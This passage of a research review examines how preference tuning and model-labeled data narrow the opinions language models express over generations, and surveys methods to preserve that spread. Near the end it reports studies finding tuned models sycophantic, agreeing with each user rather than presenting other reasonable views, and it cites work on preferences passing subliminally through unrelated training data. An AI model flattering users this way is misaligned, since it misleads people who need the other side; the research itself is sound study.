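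With many candidates per prompt, the odds of the majority opinion rise by a factor of 1.5 each round, and its share goes from 60 to 69, 77 and 84 percent, as in the toy model at β = 1. In both cases, the same 60/40 split enters twice, once in what the model writes and once in what the chooser prefers.

Ferbach and colleagues' result depends on using a single reward. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved that two preferences can both survive if the developer keeps them separate. Each selection uses one preference's reward with probability q and the other's with probability 1 − q. When the two preferences favour clearly different outputs, the model settles into a mixture whose weights approach q and 1 − q.

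Their update rule can be worked through for the two positions. Let supporters make a share q of the selections, and let each side prefer its own position over the other with probability s in a direct comparison. With many candidates per prompt, the supporting share settles at

(q + s − 1) / (2s − 1)

as long as s is larger than q and q is at least one half. If q is 0.6 and both sides choose their own position 90 percent of the time, the result is 62.5 percent, close to the real split. If they do so only two thirds of the time, the result is 80 percent. If s is 0.6 or lower, the minority disappears completely. Keeping the groups separate therefore protects a minority that cares about the difference, and gives little help to one with a mild preference.

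The experiments show the same weakness. Falahati and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and repeatedly retrained an image generator on a selection of its own pictures, with each reward favouring one class. The table shows the entropy of the generator's final class distribution, which can be at most 2.30 nats.

| Share of selections under the less common preference | Entropy (nats) |
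|---|---|
| 0% (one preference) | 0.032 |
| 10% | 0.010 |
| 20% | 0.113 |
| 30% | 0.036 |
| 40% | 0.791 |
| 50% | 1.098 |

A 70/30 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the value of 0.036 means a preference behind 30 percent of the selections had almost no effect on the final output. Five equally common preferences gave a higher entropy than two, at 1.687.

The same paper includes one experiment on text, in which GPT-2 went through repeated rounds of selection under two preferences for different reply lengths. The spread of lengths stayed wider when the two targets were further apart. The researchers chose length because it is easy to check, but it is very different from political opinion.

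*DIVE* (2025) studies models that improve by training on their own best answers. It states that the loss of diversity from preference learning builds up over iterations. To counter this, it proposes drawing candidate answers from all earlier iterations, which resembles the data accumulation that prevented model collapse.

### Leanings that pass through unrelated data

The toy model assumes that a labeler's opinion reaches the next model through replies that express it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, 2025) showed that a preference can also pass through data with no visible connection to it. A model induced to favour a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour the same animal. The effect was stronger when the two models had the same architecture, which may be the case for successive versions from one developer.

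Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that preference labels from a biased judge could also shift a model's stated preferences. A second round strengthened the shift after instruction tuning but weakened it after DPO. Both rounds used the same judge, so the experiment does not show what happens when the tuned model becomes the next judge. Both studies examined which option a model favours. A growing preference for one option would eventually narrow the distribution of the model's answers, but neither study measured the spread of that distribution on questions that divide people.

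A small, informal experiment found no similar effect from human raters. Researchers used DPO to tune four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on preferences from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy saw about 600 pairs of replies from the PRISM dataset, all from everyday conversations without political content. The researchers compared the models' answers on GlobalOpinionQA with public opinion in the four countries.

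All four models were closest to American and British opinion. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models matched their own countries about 0.02 better than they matched the others, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs 0.03 and 0.02 worse. The confidence interval for each difference included zero.

The null result is weak evidence that raters' opinions don't carry over to a model. The model was tiny, the samples were small and the effect could be too slight to detect. A null result also follows from the tuning formula, because two replies about an everyday matter do not differ in their position on, say, divorce, so the raters' choices imply no reward gap between such positions. The experiment compared countries, and no measure of narrowing was reported, so it doesn't directly test whether narrowing compounds over generations.

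### Alpaca and other released models

One of the survey comparisons includes Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by tuning LLaMA on examples written by a tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. If training on those examples easily transferred text-davinci-003's near-certainty on opinion questions, Alpaca's opinion distribution should have been very narrow too.

In the comparison by Sorensen and colleagues, it kept more entropy than Tulu and was closer to American, Japanese and German answers, by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.05 respectively.

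The comparison between Alpaca and Tulu does not show that model-written examples are safer than human ones, because Tulu's training data also included examples written by OpenAI's models. The two models' training examples also differed in number and kind, and light tuning may leave a model closer to its base. Alpaca's examples were mostly ordinary requests with one reply each, which contain little information about how the teacher model would answer a poll. Alpaca is also only one generation removed from its teacher, so it cannot show whether effects compound over successive generations.

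Longer chains exist among commercial models, but outsiders cannot see which model labeled what. Parikh provides the closest thing to a record over time, using one-word answers from 105 released models. His score measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with those of all the other models, and each extra bit means the answers are on average half as likely. Across 58 models from six major providers, scores tended to fall with release order within each lineage (correlation −0.27). Once he separated small models from flagships, the correlation was −0.12 and could easily have been chance.

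The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen lines became more conventional over time, as did the Claude line until several of its fifth-generation models moved back towards less common answers. The score measures agreement between models rather than the spread within one model. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and many other ways besides their labelers.

Parikh gives the example of DeepSeek, which deliberately trained the March 2025 version of its V3 model partly on the outputs of its own reasoning model. That version gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2, a later descendant, did so in only 7, after further training with a new reinforcement-learning method but no new pretraining. A later generation can therefore regain variety, so models don't necessarily narrow with each generation.

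He also traced the models' preference for the word "serendipity," which they chose 46 percent of the time when asked to pick any word. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 valid answers, but after instruction tuning it was the most common answer, at 14 percent. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million tuning examples, and in the examples that involve software tools, it is the word that a simulated random-word generator returned most often. One model's habit may have entered another model's training data this way. DPO then reduced the word's share to 7 percent and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2 percent, so later training steps do not always amplify habits introduced by earlier ones.

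### The experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would begin with an open base model and survey questions that divide people, with some held back for testing. For each question, researchers would prepare pairs of equally long and clear replies on opposite sides. People, or a program that picks each side as often as survey respondents did, would label the preferred replies used to tune the first model. Each tuned model would then label the pairs for the next, for about five generations.

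*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) shows how to build part of a test for narrowing opinions over successive generations. It repeats the whole RLHF cycle with a much larger reward model in place of human raters. Such a test would need a substitute that reproduces disagreement among raters, because a single reward model gives each reply only one score.

The most important comparison is with a chain that uses the first labeler for all five generations. If opinions narrow equally in both chains, the cause is repeated tuning. If they keep narrowing only in the chain with changing labelers, the labelers are passing their narrower range of opinions to the models trained on their labels. Further chains would continue from the previous model instead of restarting, mix in human labels, or use a different β.

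Researchers would need to measure the entropy of each model's opinions and their distance from the public's, in free text as well as multiple-choice answers, and repeat the measurements with several random seeds. They should also record how often a position appears in each model's replies and how often the model prefers replies that take it. Those two figures give an estimate of k, the untested quantity in the toy model, from a single generation.

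If the effect is mild, detecting it would take a large sample. At β = 2, the majority share rises from 67.0 to 68.1 percent between the second and third generations. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about 28,000 replies from each model. At β = 1, the increase between the same generations is more than 6 points, and about 600 replies from each would be enough.

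## Training methods that keep the spread, and when it is wanted

Researchers have tried to prevent narrowing by changing how the reward represents disagreement, which examples a model learns from, and whose judgements count. Only some tested the resulting model on survey questions, and none used it as a labeler.

### Several reward models instead of one

Xiao and colleagues' regularizer changes the training objective but keeps a single reward model. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead use a small set of weighted reward models in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies to a prompt, the total weight of the reward models that score the first reply higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if raters split 60/40, reward models with 60 percent of the weight should score the majority's reply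 higher.

Developers would then tune one language model on each reward model and pick one of the tuned models at random, according to the weights, to answer each request. Each tuned model may give a very narrow range of opinions, but together they preserve the split.

According to the tuning formula, this works best when tuning is strong. Suppose the starting model takes the majority position 90 percent of the time, and each reward model scores one of the two positions higher by 1, with 60 percent of them favoring the majority position. With strong tuning (β = 0.1), each tuned model almost always takes the position its reward model favors, so the mixture takes the majority position 60 percent of the time. With weaker tuning (β = 1), the starting model's preference still has some influence, and the mixture takes the majority position 88 percent of the time. With a single reward model, by contrast,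 strong tuning makes the minority position disappear.

The researchers train the reward models one at a time, each from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B:

1. They train the first reward model to match the share of raters who preferred each reply.
2. They calculate how far the set's votes are from the raters' shares on every pair.
3. They train another reward model on that remaining error, add it to the set and readjust all the weights.
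4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has eight reward models.

This procedure is a heuristic. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so no efficient method is known. They also prove that a small set can be approximately calibrated, since the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

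They tested the method on four preference datasets and compared it with the best possible single reward model, which always picks the majority's reply. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error on every dataset. However, a set that has learned nothing can also have a lower error than the single model. If a share p of the raters take the majority side, the single model's error is 1 − p. A set in which half of the weight always opposes the other half predicts 50/50 for every pair, so its error is p − 0.5. After squaring and averaging, the set's error minus the single model's is the average of p minus 0.75, so the set has the lower error when p averages below 0.75.

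| Dataset | Judgements per pair | Average majority share | Error of a 50/50 set minus error of the best single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | −0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | −0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 (from models) | 76% | +0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% | +0.09 |

On MultiPref, where people disagree most, the uninformative set would easily beat the single reward model. Beating that model is therefore good evidence of learning only on Reddit TL;DR, a small dataset of summaries. Representativeness scores have the same problem, because a model that picks every answer equally often can score well without having learned anything about people's opinions.

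None of the four datasets is a survey. Halpern and colleagues also did not tune the language models, so the effect on helpfulness and safety is unknown. Instead, they had each reward model rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed. A larger set of reward models takes more compute and storage, because the developer has to train each one and then tune, store and serve a separate language model for it.

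Survey questions ask for a first choice among several options, and a set trained only on pairs also cannot always recover the share of raters who put each option first. Suppose half of the raters rank three positions A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody puts B first. If the raters are instead spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair still splits 50/50, but a third of the raters put B first.

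### Spectrum Tuning

Ordinary next-token training reproduces a split in opinion if the examples contain it. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) developed *Spectrum Tuning*, a form of instruction tuning based on this. They drew on over 40 sources to collect more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, such as answering surveys, rating chatbot replies, writing poems in a given form and drawing from a random distribution.

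Each training sequence contains many answers to one task, in random order. If an answer responds to a question, the question comes before it. Four-fifths of the sequences open with a description of the task, and the rest omit it. The model learns only from the answers.

Suppose a sequence contains people's answers to the newspaper question. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description to use, so its expected loss is lowest if it gives the options 30, 35, 20 and 15 percent. When it predicts later answers, it can also use the earlier ones. If they all come from one person, for example, it can infer that person's leanings.

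The researchers trained base versions of three models and compared them with the original base models and the developers' tuned versions. They took the test questions from sources that did not appear in the training data. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from human answers on two of the test sets, where lower is better.

| Test set | Model | Base | Developer's tuned version | Spectrum Tuning |
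|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Machine Personality Inventory | Gemma 3 12B | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.083 |
| Machine Personality Inventory | Qwen3 14B | 0.093 | 0.405 | 0.100 |
| Machine Personality Inventory | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.087 | 0.131 | 0.063 |

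Across seven test sets and three models, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 comparisons, about as well in 10 and worse in 1. Its gains over the base models are modest, but it improves greatly on the developers' tuned versions. It also makes the distributions easier to use, because the Spectrum models put more than 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for the base models.

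The comparison does not include a responder that gives every answer equal probability, so it does not show how much of the match comes from knowledge of opinion. A test on individual respondents to the World Values Survey gives some idea. Given a person's earlier answers, the Spectrum models predicted the next one correctly 42 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 41 to 42 percent for the base models and 39 to 41 percent for the developers' versions. These differences are small, but the Spectrum models' confidence was much better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.006 for the Spectrum version of Gemma against 0.223 for Google's tuned version.

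Further experiments suggest that the improvement comes more from the varied answers than from the long sequences. Models that learned only from the first answer in each sequence matched human distributions as well as the full method did (an average divergence of 0.067 against 0.069). Training on tasks with a right answer worked less well than training on the same amount of data from tasks with varied answers (0.111 against 0.086). When the researchers started from the developers' tuned versions instead of the base models, the average divergence was again 0.069, so the method can undo most of the narrowing in models that have already been tuned.

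The Spectrum models are less helpful than the developers' tuned versions. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, they do about as well as base models and generally worse than the tuned versions. In a test with chat requests, they often ignored requirements such as "In five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single reply and keeping a faithful spread may conflict so much that developers will need separate models for the two. The main experiments do not measure safety, and a model trained this way from a base model presumably lacks the refusals that the developer's version learned.

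### Training directly on the shares

Where survey results are available, a developer can train a model on the percentages themselves, as Suh and colleagues did with their SubPOP dataset. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested what else such training changes in a model. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small tuned model, on 70 percent of the OpinionQA questions to make its answer-letter probabilities match the public's answers.

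On questions the model had not seen in training, the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and people's fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after. Without this training, raising the temperature by the same amount on every question reduced the average to 0.17. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from flatter answer distributions, and the rest from better predictions of which answers people prefer.

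Jo also trained the model separately on Pew polls about each of eight subjects. Training on any subject improved the match on nearly all the others. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on Covid-19 or politics, and on the culture around technology after training on technology companies. Jo attributes the pattern to links between the subjects. But flatter answer distributions would also improve the match on every subject, so the gains on distant subjects are weaker evidence that the model learned anything about opinion there.

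After the training, the model's accuracy fell and its answers became less certain on almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in subjects from law to mathematics. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over answer letters hurts the model's performance when only one letter is right.

The training improved the model's answers to a poll, but Jo found no visible difference in its free-text replies. Jo asked eight open questions 100 times each, including what the model thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare.

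A second experiment trained the model to write short answers to questions from the American game show *Family Feud*, each of which 100 people had answered. The model's answers to new questions matched people's slightly better, with the total variation distance falling by about 0.07, to 0.67. Accuracy on MMLU rose this time, but the model's creative writing got worse. It stopped partway through about a third of its short stories and often told jokes without the punchline.

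### Varied raters with their disagreement kept

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, changed who supplies the judgements. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, aiming for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and politics. The participants rated replies to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. When several people rated the same reply, they disagreed about 85 percent of the time.

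The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and handled the disagreement over toxicity in five ways. The table shows how much each way changed the toxicity of the models' replies, as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
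| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that a majority vote loses. However, averaging also reduces the ratings to a single number, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The advantage over a majority vote may therefore come from recording how toxic people found a reply overall, with little added by keeping each dissenting rating. The poor result for requiring full agreement is hard to interpret because that rule discards most of the data.

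This experiment gives no direct evidence about narrowing, because the researchers generated replies at temperature 0, which makes a model give the same reply every time, and did not use survey questions. The result is encouraging for safety, since keeping the disagreement made the models less toxic.

The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects a model's replies. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic replies than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The differences were small, between 0.03 and 0.05, but consistent across the seven models.

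In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a large model answers a survey question several times, each time after reading a comment from a different small model trained on the news or social media of one political community. The system then averages the resulting distributions, weighting each community by its share of the population. This requires access to the large model's token probabilities but no retraining of that model. It came closer than the alternatives to national answers on GlobalOpinionQA, but each answer takes several model calls.

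In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) train models to match the style of human replies in each language and kind of conversation. They did not test opinions. Their training penalizes a reply when features such as its length fall outside the range typical of people. A model that always gave the same typical reply would not be penalized, so this part of the method does not by itself preserve variety.

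### When a model supplies the data

These methods preserve the spread in their training data, so if an AI labels that data, they would learn the AI's spread. If ten copies of a tuned model choose the same reply 97 percent of the time, a pairwise calibrated set will learn a 97/3 split. Models can disagree, since the ten model-based scores in the PersonalLLM dataset put an average of only 76 percent on the majority side. But Halpern and colleagues did not check whether the models disagreed on the same pairs as people do.

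Spectrum Tuning and direct training have the same problem if a tuned model writes the answers. The method that Ali and colleagues tested would serve no purpose with a single labeler, because there would be no demographic variety to retain.

A tuned model's estimates of how people would answer might be better training data than its own choices. Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated percentages were much closer to people's answers than its letter probabilities were. A developer could train directly on such percentages, or sample answers from them for Spectrum Tuning. A labeler could also estimate what share of people would prefer each reply instead of choosing one. The new model would learn any errors in those estimates, including stereotypes about groups. None of these studies tested these approaches.

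### The case against matching a population

A method that keeps the spread of opinions is useful only if a developer should want that spread. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a tool for understanding models and caution against indiscriminately optimizing for it as a benchmark.

A model that faithfully matches a population's opinions also reproduces its prejudices, which is one reason for caution. Halpern and colleagues partly address this by dropping reward models that disagree with raters far more often than necessary. They prove that this reduces calibration only slightly if the set of reward models is already very well calibrated. But they define outliers by how often a reward model disagrees with people, regardless of what it endorses, so their method would keep a widely shared prejudice and could drop a harmless but unusual taste.

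The definition is also lenient where people are divided, because a reward model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with raters more than twice as often as the best one does. On MultiPref, even the best would disagree with about 37 percent of judgements, so an outlier would have to disagree with more than 74 percent.

Another reason is that someone must choose which population the model should match. In the surveys used by Durmus and colleagues, Russians were about twice as likely as Americans to prefer a strong economy to a good democracy. An assistant used in both countries could match one of them, match an average that describes neither, or match each user's country and so tell Russians and Americans different things about democracy.

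Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend choosing raters as a survey organization would choose respondents, by defining the target population, recruiting by quota and weighting the results. Developers seem to be moving the other way, since an analysis the paper cites found that they virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds for major models after 2022.

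Even if an assistant samples opinions from the right population and none of them is prejudiced, a single sampled opinion serves the person asking badly. In the car-free streets example, a resident who asks such an assistant gets one of the three positions at random, and may get a different one by asking again. A reply that gives all three positions and the reasons for each is more useful. Halpern and colleagues similarly write that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects, though apparently neutral replies can contain hidden bias and too many refusals make a system less useful.

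The objection applies to what the assistant gives the user, so a developer can address it and still keep the spread inside the system. With a pairwise calibrated set of tuned models, for example, the developer can query every model and combine the replies into one overview, instead of picking one model at random. Current assistants could benefit from this, since Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that a typical reply covered only about two of six viewpoints.

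### Where spread is the point

A survey simulation has to reproduce disagreement, including prejudice, because a researcher who wants to know how common a hostile view is needs an accurate figure. The researcher has already chosen which population to represent, so that is not a problem. For a single question, it may be enough to ask a tuned model for the percentages. When simulated people's answers must fit together across many questions, the model has to be able to take on a respondent's outlook, which Spectrum Tuning trains it to do.

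Creative work needs variety, but there is usually no population whose answers the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues gave models only a description of each open-ended task and counted the different valid answers in 100 attempts. The Spectrum models averaged 36.7, compared with 11.7 for the developers' tuned versions, which repeated themselves, and 5.8 for the base models, most of whose answers were invalid. The arguments about prejudice are weaker here, because a writer who asks for 20 story ideas can discard the bad ones.

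Labeling is the use most closely tied to narrowing in later models. When raters split 60/40 over two replies, a label of 0.6 is more accurate than a label of 1, and using it doesn't give any user a random opinion. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should keep disagreement as an end in itself and publish every rater's judgement, as the makers of HelpSteer2 eventually did.

They also answer the objection that a system must often settle on one decision. A divided court issues one binding ruling but records the dissenting opinions, and a preference dataset could do the same. They concede that this takes more money and computation. The developer must also decide which disagreements to keep, and may not want a labeler to be divided over a reply that contains, say, instructions for violence just because some raters liked it.

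### The user who disagrees

All of these arguments are about spread across a model's answers as a whole. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that what matters is how a model responds to a particular user whose view others reasonably reject.

The concern is sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with whoever is talking to them. Suppose 60 percent of users support a proposal and 40 percent oppose it, and the assistant agrees with each of them. Its answers would split 60/40 overall, so the distance between its answers and the population's would be zero, but no user would hear the other side.

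They trace the problem to preference tuning. Earlier work they cite found that raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes prefer well-written agreement to correct disagreement. Tuning then strengthens this preference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that an assistant discussing contested values should acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses and point out where other reasonable views conflict with the user's. It should also change its position only for reasons such as new evidence, not because the user is displeased or insistent. They scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100 against these criteria. Both models tended to follow the user's view and scored low on changing position for good reasons.

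The test is small, and newer models have replaced the two it covered. The score also depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a good reason, which the paper acknowledges is open to dispute. But the main point does not depend on the test, because the example of the agreeable assistant is enough to show that a model can match the distribution of opinions and still hold one-sided conversations.

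Spectrum Tuning trains a model to predict a person's next answer from their earlier ones. A simulated respondent needs this skill, but an assistant could use it to tell people what they already think. None of the main experiments described here measured how a model replies to someone who has just stated an opinion.

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider matching a population's opinions necessary for the uses it suits. Their own proposal also relies on some information about the spread, since an assistant can point out a conflict with other reasonable views only if it has learned those views. A model that resisted pressure but had learned only the majority's position would give every dissenting user the same reply.
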